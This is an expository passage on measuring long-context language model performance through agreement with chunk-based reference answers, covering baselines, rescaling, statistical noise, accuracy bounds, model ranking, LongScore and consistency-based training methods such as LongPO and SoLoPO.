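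The last option is to have a judge model read both answers and score their agreement according to written instructions. A judge can accept "the docks" for "the harbour" and treat a wrong ending as more serious than a missing innkeeper. But its scores can change from run to run or with the order of the answers, and a judge that has memorised the novel may compare the answers with what it memorised instead of with each other. Having the judge label each pair of chapter sentences as matching, differing in detail or conflicting gives the tester more information than a mark out of ten.

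Testers can also use Adeola's design to check any of these measures with little effort. The tester takes about fifty answers and makes two versions of each, one reworded and one with a wrong name or outcome, then counts how often the measure scores the reworded version higher. Nobody has to read a novel to find the errors, because the tester introduced them. A measure that often fails to score the reworded version higher shouldn't be the main score.

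### Failed outputs

A score may be low because the model refused, ran out of output tokens halfway through a list, or returned text that the tester's program can't read, rather than because the two answers disagree. Unreadable text is a real risk in the benchmark's location task, which requires answers in JSON, a strict data format.

If failures count as zero, a model that fails on most of the novels can get the same low average as one that gives complete but poor answers on all of them. A higher output limit might fix the failures but wouldn't improve the poor answers.

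Failures can also raise the score. If the model refuses in both conditions, the two refusals are nearly identical and their cosine similarity is close to 1. Two empty lists have a Jaccard overlap of 0/0, which a program might wrongly count as a perfect match.

A program can catch most failures before scoring. The service that runs the model usually reports why each answer ended, so the tester can tell a summary that hit the output limit at chapter 20 from one that the model ended there on its own. Ending early without hitting a limit is a real omission and belongs in the average. The tester can retry technical failures, with the same number of attempts in both conditions. Retries matter most for the reference, because if 2% of chapter calls fail, 42% of 27-chapter novels will have at least one gap. Under the latest-value rule, a gap can leave a character's old location in place without any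 warning.

Dropping the remaining failures is risky, because the model may fail on the hardest books, and the average over the others would then be too high. A tester can report the failure rate, the average for books where both conditions worked, and the average with failures counted as zero. The failure rate may itself be a finding. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), which gave models questionnaires, treats refusal as behaviour to measure. In it, 1.9% of answers were missing under neutral instructions and 0.7% when the models had to simulate a human.

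### The chance baseline and the repeat ceiling

Even without failures, a raw score of 0.58 is hard to interpret until the tester knows the typical score for unrelated answers and for two answers the model gives to the same prompt.

The chance baseline is the score from pairing each long-context answer with the reference for a different book. It can be high. *RECOM* (2026) scored models' answers to Reddit questions with BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token using embeddings. The answers scored 85.3% to 86.6%, but random pairs scored 84.2%. Because similarity can rise with length, the tester should calculate a separate baseline for each length group, using pairs of answers of similar length. Hamilton and colleagues report one baseline per model for all lengths.

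The repeat ceiling varies too much between tasks for a tester to reuse a figure from another study. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between metaphor ratings from two separate sessions through the API, but only 0.66 to 0.91 through the ChatGPT website. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* found a correlation of only about 0.53 between answers to the same questionnaire item asked twice in one run.

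Repeat runs are still needed when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, is set to zero. Rounding differences and unannounced model updates still change the output, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025). It suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, and recommends turning off caching. Otherwise the service may return a stored copy of the first answer, which would make the ceiling, the agreement between repeat runs, look perfect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because it can change the model's behaviour.

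A test's ceiling can come from repeated whole-text answers or from repeated references. Repeated references are the better choice, since they give the score long-context answers would reach if they were as good and as steady as the short ones. If long inputs make a model erratic, the whole-text ceiling falls, and using it would hide part of the effect the tester wants to measure.

With a baseline b and a ceiling c, the tester can rescale a score s:

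rescaled score = (s − b) / (c − b)

The result is 0 when the two answers agree only as much as chance would predict, and 1 when they agree as closely as the model's repeat runs agree with each other. *BERTScore* (2019) uses the same formula with a ceiling of 1 and takes its baseline from a million random sentence pairs. Neuroscientists call the ceiling a noise ceiling, and *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) divides its scores by a noise ceiling.

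Rescaling can change how large a drop in scores looks. GPT-4.1's time scores fell from 0.58 on the shortest novels to 0.38 on the longest. The baseline was 0.35, so its margin above the baseline fell from 0.23 to 0.03. All the ceilings in this table are assumed.

| Assumed ceiling | 0.58 becomes | 0.38 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

The raw score falls by about a third, but with a ceiling of 0.90, the rescaled score falls by almost nine tenths. The higher rescaled score depends heavily on the ceiling, while the lower one stays near zero in every row.

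Rescaling also magnifies errors when the baseline and the ceiling are close together. With RECOM's baseline of 0.842 and an assumed ceiling of 0.90, an error of 0.01 in the raw score becomes 0.17 after rescaling. A tester with a gap that narrow needs a different measure. Negative rescaled scores should not be raised to zero, because a score clearly below chance, like Gemma 3 27b's on summaries, is a useful sign that outputs failed.

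### Telling a length effect from noise

A score can fall between short and long texts because the model happened to answer badly that day, or because the long books happened to be difficult. Repeated runs reduce only the first kind of noise. Adapting Miller's formula to n books with K runs each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between books + variance between runs / K) / n

In Miller's worked example with yes-or-no scores, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and six runs cut it by five ninths, but additional runs could never cut it by more than two thirds. After a few runs per question, money is better spent on adding books than on further runs.

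*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method for detecting whether a change to a prompt changes a model's answers. A tester can adapt it to check whether the two conditions really differ for one book.

1. Build the reference k times from fresh chapter answers, and run the whole text k times.
2. Calculate the similarity between every two references, and between every reference and every long-context answer.
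3. Measure how much these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups, repeat the calculation, and do this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. Three runs per condition give six answers, which can be split in only 20 ways, so the p-value can't go below 0.05. Five runs allow 252 splits. A tester who repeats this for forty novels should expect about two false alarms at the 5% level. The standard correction divides 0.05 by forty, giving a threshold of 0.00125, which takes at least six runs per condition to reach.

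The result also depends on the embedding model. When Rauba and colleagues told a model to act as a doctor before asking it a medical question, the test found a significant change in the answers with three embedding models but not with a fourth. In another experiment, role-play instructions had no detectable effect once the prompt reached 800 tokens, perhaps because they matter less in a longer prompt. It is unknown how well the test works on a text as long as a novel.

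A significant difference between the two sets of answers could have a cause other than length. Summaries of single chapters tend to repeat background, so the two sets would probably differ in style even for a short story. The tester should run the same comparison on short texts and attribute to length only the extra difference on long ones.

Some books are harder than others, so comparing scores across different books adds noise. A paired comparison removes this noise by testing the same book at two input lengths, as Hamilton and colleagues did by cutting the surplus chapters, and taking the difference in score for each book. The uncertainty then depends on how much those differences vary.

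Confidence intervals should be based on the number of documents, not the number of questions, because answers about the same novel tend to be right or wrong together. For one reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. If a tester asks 20 questions about each of ten novels, and the correlation between scores within a novel is 0.3, the 200 questions carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers one solution, a bootstrap that estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups of questions. In the benchmark based on novels, each model's 1,440 long-context answers per task still come from only forty texts.

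### What ten novels can establish

With few documents, confidence intervals can be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores. The usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 yes-or-no questions, and less often with fewer. Adjusting for grouped questions didn't fix the problem in small samples. If a model's answers match on all ten novels, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 72% to 100%.

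For average scores, the margin depends on how much scores vary between novels, which Hamilton and colleagues don't report. The table therefore gives the margins of 95% intervals for three assumed values of the standard deviation between novels. The last column gives the number of novels needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.10 between two groups of different books.

| Standard deviation | Margin for ten novels | Margin for the difference between two groups of ten | Novels needed per group |
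|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | ±0.07 | ±0.09 | 17 |
| 0.20 | ±0.14 | ±0.19 | 64 |
| 0.30 | ±0.21 | ±0.28 | 143 |

Llama 4 Scout's fall from 0.10 to 0.07 on locations is well within the margin in every row. GPT-4.1's fall from 0.58 to 0.38 on time is just outside the margin if the standard deviation is 0.20 and inside it if the standard deviation is 0.30. Among falls between neighbouring groups, only those of Gemma 3 27b and DeepSeek V3 on summaries exceed the margin in every row, and those probably come from failed outputs and from novels that didn't fit in the context window.

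All seven models scored lower on locations above 64,000 tokens. Because they all read the same books, this may not be stronger evidence than a lower score from one model. If the ten novels in the longer group happen to have more minor characters, every model's score would drop.

Scoring the same ten novels at both input lengths measures the difference much more precisely than scoring a separate group of ten at each length. If the standard deviation is 0.20 and the correlation between a book's two scores is 0.8, using the same books reduces the margin of error for the difference from 0.19 to 0.09. Separate groups would need nearly forty books each to match that.

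## What agreement does and does not show about accuracy

Suppose a model's long-context answers to multiple-choice questions about novels agree with the chunk-based reference 70% of the time. If the reference is 80% accurate, the long-context answers could be right on anywhere from 50% to 90% of the questions. The tester can conclude even less about accuracy from agreement between summaries.

### What a broken rule proves

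*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a method for finding mistakes in models whose answers nobody can check, for example because the model outperforms every human or because the question is about the future. The method pairs a relation P between inputs with a relation Q between answers, chosen so that whenever P holds for the inputs, Q must hold for the true answers. If P holds but the model's answers break Q, at least one of those answers is wrong.

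A model might give Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. A team has to get through the group stage to win, so its chance of getting through must be at least as high. If the model puts Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage at 40%, at least one forecast is wrong, but the two numbers aren't enough to tell which.

For a book, P means that the chapters make up the whole text, and Q means that the combining rule turns the chapter answers into the whole-text answer. If a model's answers about a 27-chapter novel break the rule, at least one of the 28 answers (one per chapter and one for the whole text) is wrong. With the latest-value rule, the tester can usually narrow the error down to the whole-text answer or the last chapter answer that mentions the character, although a later chapter answer may have wrongly left the character out.

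Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). The table shows how often two ratings that should have been equal or nearly equal differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
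|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large differences were rare, but some were severe. In one position, the program recommended a move, then cut its estimate of the player's chance of winning from 68% to 0% after the move was played. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also used an algorithm to evolve boards that would cause large differences, and it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, so the measured failure rate depends partly on which boards are tested.

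Other evidence sometimes shows which answer is wrong. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran similar chess tests on six language models, which could decline to rate a position. The models declined to rate 1,367 rotated positions and described 1,324 of them as illegal or impossible. In 818 cases they gave as their reason that one side had more than one king, but every board had exactly one king of each colour, so the models had clearly misread the rotated boards. A tester working with novels could ask for a supporting quotation with each answer and have a program check that the quotation is in the text.

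Perfect agreement between a model's long-context and short-context answers does not show that the answers are correct. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that when two experts disagree, at least one must have made a mistake, but both could be entirely wrong even if they agree on everything. For example, a model would get a perfect agreement score if it answered "the farm" for every character, whether it was given one chapter or the whole book.

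The bail decisions that Fluri and colleagues studied are a less extreme example. GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to a suspect but approved it for the same suspect with a worse criminal record in only 78 of 1,560 cases. The researchers suggest that the model was fairly consistent because it had only a few facts about each suspect and could apply a simple rule to them. A model can apply such a rule consistently even if the rule is legally unsound.

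### When the rule is only approximately true

One of the chess checks, which compares a position's rating before and after the best move, is looser than the others. The rating should barely change, but some change is normal because the outcome becomes a little more certain as the game goes on. Fluri and colleagues therefore don't count small differences as failures.

The rules for combining chapter answers can be much less exact. In the six-chapter story with a calendar, even a perfect reader would break the rule by 25 days. Let δ be this gap between the combined correct chapter answers and the correct answer for the whole text, and let d be the gap between the model's reference and its long-context answer. Then

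error in the reference + error in the long-context answer ≥ d − δ

where the error in the reference is its distance from the total that correct chapter answers would give. With δ at 25 days, a disagreement of 20 days doesn't prove any error. A disagreement of 40 days proves errors that add up to at least 15.

For summaries, nobody knows how large δ is. A perfect reader who summarised a chapter after reading only that chapter, and again after finishing the book, would write two different sentences. GPT-4.1's agreement score of 0.82 on the longest novels therefore doesn't prove that it made any mistakes.

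A system can break an exact rule without being faulty. An earlier study found that Stockfish, another chess program, often rated equivalent positions differently when it looked ten half-moves ahead. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced the result, then let the program search further. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the differences always disappeared beyond some depth. They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves, which changes when the board is reflected. When two ratings differed, at least one was inaccurate, as the proof requires, but both were rough estimates from a search that had stopped early, and the code had no bug.

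### False alarms in tests of language models

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the full results of the 560,000 tests mentioned earlier. The share of real faults averaged 62% but varied widely. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the software used for the tests, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

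Changes to the input caused the most false alarms. For instance, a rule that introduced spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul".

Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% arose because the similarity measure didn't match different ways of saying that the answer was unknown. The comparison caused no false alarms on a task where the model chose between three fixed labels.

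Repeating a test doesn't reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran each of 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Among the failures they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms occurred in all ten runs. Of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input, 46% did. A bad combining rule would probably cause equally persistent false alarms, since it is the same on every run.

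The researchers also had gold labels for the original inputs, so they could check whether the answers in passing tests were correct. The table shows the share of all tests in each group, and the shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

About a third of the passing tests had a wrong original answer, and the relations detected only about a quarter of the wrong answers. These figures are partly due to a task that had several acceptable answers but a gold label that allowed only one. But even on the task with three fixed labels, 28% of the passing tests had a wrong answer. Most of these tests changed the wording of short texts, so the rates may be quite different for chapters and whole novels.

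### Limits on accuracy when answers match exactly

A tester can draw firmer conclusions when each question has one correct answer and two answers either match or don't. Let a be the accuracy of the reference, l the accuracy of the long-context answers, and g the share of questions on which the two agree. Then

max(0, a + g − 1) ≤ l ≤ 1 − |a − g|

Suppose there are 100 questions, the reference is right on 80, and the two sets of answers agree on 70, so that a = 0.8 and g = 0.7. In the worst case, all 30 disagreements are on questions that the reference got right. The long-context answers are then wrong on those 30 and on the 20 that the reference got wrong, because they agree with it there, so they are right on 50.

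In the best case, the reference is right on all 70 questions where the answers agree. It is also right on 10 of the disagreements, so the long-context answers are wrong there. On the other 20, the reference is wrong and the long-context answers could all be right, for a total of 90 correct answers. Long-context accuracy is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9.

The same reasoning gives the general formula. Let x be the share of questions on which the two answers agree and are right. Long-context accuracy is at least x, and x is at least a + g − 1, because two groups whose shares add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. The other long-context answers can be right only where the two answers disagree and the reference is wrong, which happens on a share 1 − a − g + x of the questions. Long-context accuracy is therefore at most 1 − a − g + 2x. Since x can't be larger than a or g, this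 is at most 1 − |a − g|.

The tester can limit the possible drop in accuracy from the reference answers to the long-context answers without knowing the reference accuracy, a. Subtracting the lower limit on long-context accuracy from a shows that the drop can't exceed 1 − g, where g is the agreement rate. With agreement of 0.95, for example, using the whole text lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points on the questions tested. But the tester can't tell from agreement alone whether accuracy fell from 95% to 90% or from 30% to 25%.

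Low agreement also limits how accurate both sets of answers can be. At least one answer is wrong in every disagreement, so the two error rates must add up to at least 1 − g. If a tester needs both sets to be at least 90% accurate, agreement below 80% shows that at least one set isn't. Corrada-Emmanuel uses similar logic to build alarms. In one example, two judges each sorted 25 comparisons into three categories. He showed from the number of times each judge used each category that at least one judge was at most about 46% accurate on at least one category.

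These limits still hold if the combining rule is flawed, because a bad rule only lowers the accuracy of the reference. But if the reference is poor, even a small drop from it leaves accuracy low.

None of this applies to similarity scores. Two matching answers to a multiple-choice question are either both right or both wrong, but two very similar summaries can differ in one crucial fact, as with the false near-copies in Adeola's experiment. A score of 0.82 also doesn't mean that two summaries agree on 82% of their statements. GPT-4.1's summary score therefore doesn't show that its accuracy fell by at most 0.18. To get such a limit, a tester would have to replace the summary with questions that have fixed answers, such as whether each character is alive, dead or missing at the end.

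### What agreement would show if errors were independent

Getting a single estimate of accuracy from agreement requires an assumption about how errors coincide. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) starts from the intuition that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. Its method estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four data sets without labels. But the intuition fails if the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

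The simplest assumption is that errors are independent and that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the wrong options. With k options per question, the expected agreement is

g = al + (1 − a)(1 − l)/(k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models answer correctly, and the second covers those where both choose the same wrong option. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this formula to calculate how often two models would agree by chance. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often.

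Suppose the reference is 90% accurate, the long-context answers are 60% accurate and each question has four options. Both are right on 54% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so we would expect them to agree on about 55%.

A tester who knows the accuracy of the reference could use the formula in reverse to estimate long-context accuracy. With 90% reference accuracy, four options and 70% observed agreement, the estimate is 77%. But if the long-context answer repeats the reference's mistake whenever the reference is wrong, 70% agreement means that both are right on 60% of questions and wrong in the same way on 10%. The long-context answers are then only 60% accurate, so the estimate is 17 percentage points too high.

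### Why one model's errors are not independent

In a consistency test, both answers come from the same model, so they are likely to share some mistakes. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (2026), Byerly and Khashabi studied a method that relies on errors being independent. It samples several answers to the same question and combines them, for example by majority vote, in the hope that random mistakes will cancel out. They tested eight models on seven sets of tasks with long inputs, with eight samples per question. The method gave a statistically significant improvement in only 3 of the 56 combinations of model and task.

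They attribute this to position bias, a model's tendency to use information from some parts of its input better than from others. In one experiment, models had to identify which of 30 documents contained the answer to a question. When the right document was at the end, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. With one prompt format, accuracy was only about 10% when the right document was in the last third, and eight independent samples with that accuracy would all be wrong 43% of the time. The large effect of the right document's position on accuracy is more telling, because every sample had the documents in the same order and so had the same disadvantage.

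These experiments compared repeated answers to the same long input of up to about 10,000 tokens. A consistency test compares answers to different inputs, such as a whole novel and one of its chapters. A fact in the middle of the novel may be near the start of its chapter, so position bias could make the answer from the whole novel wrong without affecting the answer from the chapter. The test can detect this kind of error.

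The test is more likely to miss mistakes that a model makes regardless of context length. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to short trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 additional samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. If the same is true of questions about books, agreement could improve faster than accuracy as models get larger.

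Tan and colleagues also tested a method that flags an answer as doubtful when repeated samples differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 at telling inconsistent errors from correct answers, but 0.36 to 0.54 when the errors were self-consistent.

The causes of these errors are uncertain, but Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be one. With a novel, a model might give the same wrong answer in both conditions because it interprets a sarcastic remark literally or reproduces the ending of a film version that differs from the book.

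The chess tests provide an example of mistakes that carry over between inputs. Hu and colleagues measured ratings in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. When they reflected a board from left to right, Kimi K2 Turbo's rating changed by an average of 95 centipawns. But its ratings of the original positions differed from Stockfish's by an average of 396, so much of the error must have been the same for both boards. (The comparison of reflected boards leaves out 110 of the 500 pairs, mostly because the model didn't rate both positions.)

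Using a second model to build the reference could expose some of these shared mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A disagreement between two models could also come from a difference between them that is unrelated to text length.

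### Four ways the two answers can be right or wrong

The table shows how each combination of right and wrong answers affects the agreement score, with examples based on the six-chapter story. The last two columns assume that the reference is 90% accurate, the long-context answers are 60% accurate and each question has four options. They differ only in whether the errors are independent or the long-context answers repeat every mistake in the reference.

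| Case | Example | Effect on score | Share if errors are independent | Share if mistakes repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Both place Ruth at the harbour | Raises it | 54% | 60% |
| Both wrong alike | Both miss Victor's return ashore | Raises it | 1.3% | 10% |
| Only the short answer right | The whole-text answer misses Victor boarding the ship | Lowers it | 36% | 30% |
| Only the long answer right | The chapter answer wrongly guesses which "house" Agnes went to | Lowers it | 6% | 0% |

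For the remaining 2.7% of questions in the independent column, both answers are wrong but different, which also lowers the score. Agreement is therefore about 55% with independent errors and 70% with repeated mistakes, although the accuracies are identical.

The fall in accuracy equals the share of questions where only the short-context answer is right minus the share where only the long-context answer is right. This is 36 − 6 = 30 percentage points in one column and 30 − 0 = 30 in the other. The agreement score can't be used to calculate this difference because both kinds of disagreement lower it equally. Short-context answers are usually more accurate, so most disagreements will probably be long-context errors.

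Where the two answers agree, they are right or wrong together, so those questions don't affect the difference in accuracy. To measure how far accuracy fell, a person would need to check only the disagreements, which are about 45 of every 100 questions in the first column and 30 in the second. To find out how accurate the long-context answers are, they would also have to check some of the agreements, because shared mistakes appear only among those.

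## Comparing one model with another

Agreement scores can't rank models, because each model's answers are compared only with its own other answers. Suppose model A answers 95% of questions correctly from chunks and 80% from whole texts, and its two sets of answers agree 80% of the time. Model B answers half the questions correctly in both conditions and gives the same answers each time, so its agreement is 100%, although it is less accurate than A. The table shows one way to get these figures from 100 questions.

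| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 80 | 50 |
| Only the short-context answer right | 15 | 0 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 5 | 0 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 0 | 50 |

Ranking the models by agreement puts B first, although A gets 30 more questions right on whole texts. Most of A's disagreements are on 15 questions that it gets right from chunks but wrong from the whole text. B's score shows that B does no worse as texts get longer. That might interest a developer checking whether a long context window works, but it doesn't help someone choosing a model to read contracts.

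Chance baselines also differ between models, and correcting for them can change the ranking. On time estimates for novels of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 and Gemma 3 27b scored 0.50. But the chance baseline, which is the score for unrelated answers, is 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.22 for Gemma. Rescaling the scores so that each model's baseline becomes 0 and the ceiling stays at 1 puts Gemma ahead, with 0.36 to GPT-4.1's 0.29.

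### Change with length

A tester can learn more from how each model's score changes as the texts get longer. If a model always names fewer characters when it reads a whole book, this lowers its score at every length, so the effect partly cancels out when the tester compares its scores across lengths. Between the shortest and the longest novels in the benchmark, GPT-4.1's time score fell by 0.20, while Llama 4 Scout's rose by 0.03 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 0.08. GPT-4.1 started highest of the three and ended lowest, which a single average would hide. On locations, all three models lost 0.07 or 0.08. That loss is about half of GPT-4.1's starting score and about four fifths of Llama 4 Scout's, so the tester should also report the starting scores.

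The change alone can't rank models either. Model B's change is zero at every length, which still looks better than A's.

### Sharing a reference between models

One remedy is to have a single strong model answer the questions about each chunk, then compare every candidate's whole-text answers with that reference. Suppose the reference is 95% accurate, each question has four options and errors are independent. Model A would then score about 0.76 and model B about 0.48, which ranks them correctly. Comparing seven models this way also requires only one set of chunk answers instead of seven.

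But the score is now closer to an estimate of whole-text accuracy. It no longer measures consistency across lengths, so it doesn't show A's 15-point loss on whole texts. A tester who cares about that loss has to keep the self-referenced score in a separate column.

A shared reference may also favour models related to the reference model, such as others from the same developer. If the reference is 90% accurate, an unrelated candidate is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent, they agree on about 73% of questions. A related model that repeats all of the reference's mistakes scores its own accuracy plus ten percentage points, so it would score higher than the unrelated candidate even if it were right on only 63% of questions. The reference model has to be excluded from the ranking, and a candidate that answers every question correctly would score only 90%.

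Several models can supply the reference by voting on each answer. If three models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because capable models tend to make similar mistakes. Using three models also triples the number of chunk calls, and voting works only for answers short enough to match exactly. When scoring a candidate, the tester should exclude answers from that candidate and related models from the vote, so different candidates are scored against slightly different references.

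A small majority can be a sign that the reference answer is wrong. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, took the most common of 32 answers that a small model gave to the same mathematics or science question. That answer was wrong in 41 of the 916 cases where at least half of the samples agreed on it, and in 338 of the 577 cases where fewer did. These votes came from repeated samples of one model, so a vote between models may behave differently. Dropping questions with weak majorities would make a pooled reference more accurate, but it would also remove many of the hardest questions.

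The most informative remedy is to report short-context accuracy next to agreement. For models A and B, the accuracy limits from the previous section then put A's whole-text accuracy between 75% and 85% and B's at exactly 50%. This shows that A is more accurate than B on whole texts, without anyone having to read a whole book.

Someone still has to label the chunks. Reading 100 chapters of average length takes about 30 hours at the speed Liu, Zhu and colleagues give, and would cost roughly $550 to $900 at the rates Karpinska and colleagues paid. The limits also depend on the accuracy of the combined reference, which can be wrong even when the chapter answers are accurate if the combining rule is flawed.

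### LongScore

A tester who has gold labels at every length can measure the loss directly. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *100-LongBench* to separate a model's handling of long texts from its general skill at a task. Their benchmark has eight tasks, including question answering, summarising and counting passages. For most tasks, they added documents of a similar kind around the relevant one until the input reached the chosen length. They also removed questions that a model could answer well without any documents.

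They first define a model's base ability as its average score S at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens:

base ability = (S₂ₖ + S₄ₖ + S₆ₖ) / 3

LongScore is then the relative change from base ability at a longer length l:

LongScore = (Sₗ − base ability) / base ability

Yang and colleagues also applied the formula to published results from RULER, a set of synthetic tests of retrieval, tracing, counting and question answering. They used the score at 4,000 tokens as base ability. Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.5 at 4,000 tokens and 66.6 at 128,000, so its LongScore is (66.6 − 96.5) / 96.5, or −31%. Yi 34B's score fell from 93.3 to 77.3 over the same range, giving a LongScore of −17%. The table gives averages over five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with ranks in brackets.

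| Model | Base ability | Average score | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 88.2 (1) | −8.6% (2) |
| Yi 34B | 93.3 | 86.3 (2) | −7.5% (1) |
| Phi-3 medium | 93.3 | 79.1 (3) | −15.1% (4) |
| LWM 7B | 82.3 | 70.8 (4) | −13.9% (3) |

Both changes in rank come from the longest inputs. Without the results at 128,000 tokens, the average LongScores would be about −3% for Llama and −5% for Yi, and about −6% for Phi-3 and −12% for LWM, so the order would match that of the ordinary scores. A tester should therefore check the LongScore at each length before relying on the average.

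The ranks changed more on the eight tasks in 100-LongBench. Qwen2.5-14B had the best average score of four models, 40.7, but the worst LongScore, −31.1%. Llama 3.1 8B rose from third by average score to first by LongScore. Llama 3.2 1B rose from last to second, although its average score was only 20.4.

Yang and colleagues argue that LongScore reflects long-context ability more accurately than ordinary scores, which mostly follow base ability. That is reasonable if the goal is to compare methods for extending a context window, but someone who wants correct answers about long documents should still choose Qwen2.5-14B over Llama 3.2 1B. Although LongScore uses labels, it has the same weakness here as agreement, giving model A −16% and model B 0%.

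LongScore can also miss changes in individual answers that agreement would detect. A model that is right on 80% of questions at both lengths has a LongScore of 0%, even if it gets completely different questions wrong at each length and its answers agree on only 60% of questions.

LongScore becomes unreliable when base ability is low, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A two-point error in the long-context score changes LongScore by about 3 percentage points if base ability is 60, but by 20 if it is 10. This weakens one of their arguments for the metric, that it separates models more clearly. For two ways of extending a context window, the average scores were 13.9 and 15.8, while the LongScores were −27.7% and −18.4%. Base ability was about 19 in both cases, so expressing scores as a percentage of it makes every difference about five times as large, including differences due to noise.

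### Training a model to match its own short-context answers

Agreement is harder to interpret when developers have trained models to increase it. Several training methods do this by using a model's behaviour on a short text to correct its behaviour on a long one.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongPO*, build the training data without human labels:

1. Take a document of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and pick a chunk of up to 32,000 at random.
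2. Have the model write an instruction based on the chunk.
3. Have the model respond to the instruction once with only the chunk and once with the whole document.
4. Mark the chunk response as preferred and the whole-document response as rejected, without checking whether either is right.
5. Train the model to favour the preferred response when it reads the whole document.

The training step adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones while limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. Ordinary DPO measures this drift by comparing the model being trained with the original model when both are given the same long document. Because the original model performs poorly on long documents, Chen and colleagues give it only the chunk instead. They then repeat the process with documents of up to 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

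The first round of LongPO raised Mistral-7B's score on ∞Bench, a labelled test with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, from 13.8 to 39.3. Ordinary DPO on the same data raised it only to 25.6 and worsened the model's performance on short texts. With LongPO, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with short questions, rose from 59.2 to 60.0.

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, penalise inconsistency more directly. They use questions that require facts from several documents. The short version of each input contains only the relevant documents, about 1,100 tokens on average, and the long version adds unrelated ones to reach about 7,500. The model writes 32 answers from the short version, and the researchers use gold answers to pick a preferred and a rejected one, so the method needs labels.

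The training then has two parts. One teaches the model to favour the preferred answer when it reads the short version. The other adds a penalty when the preferred answer's probability p depends on the length of the input. In its simplest form, and leaving out a constant weight, the penalty is

|log p(answer | short version) − log p(answer | long version)|

Sun and colleagues got worse results when they applied the penalty to rejected answers too. They suggest that rejected answers, such as "No answer", may not use the relevant information. The best variant raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on realistic questions about documents from 34.4 to 49.5. The score reached 45.3 when they used the same preference method to train the model directly on long inputs.

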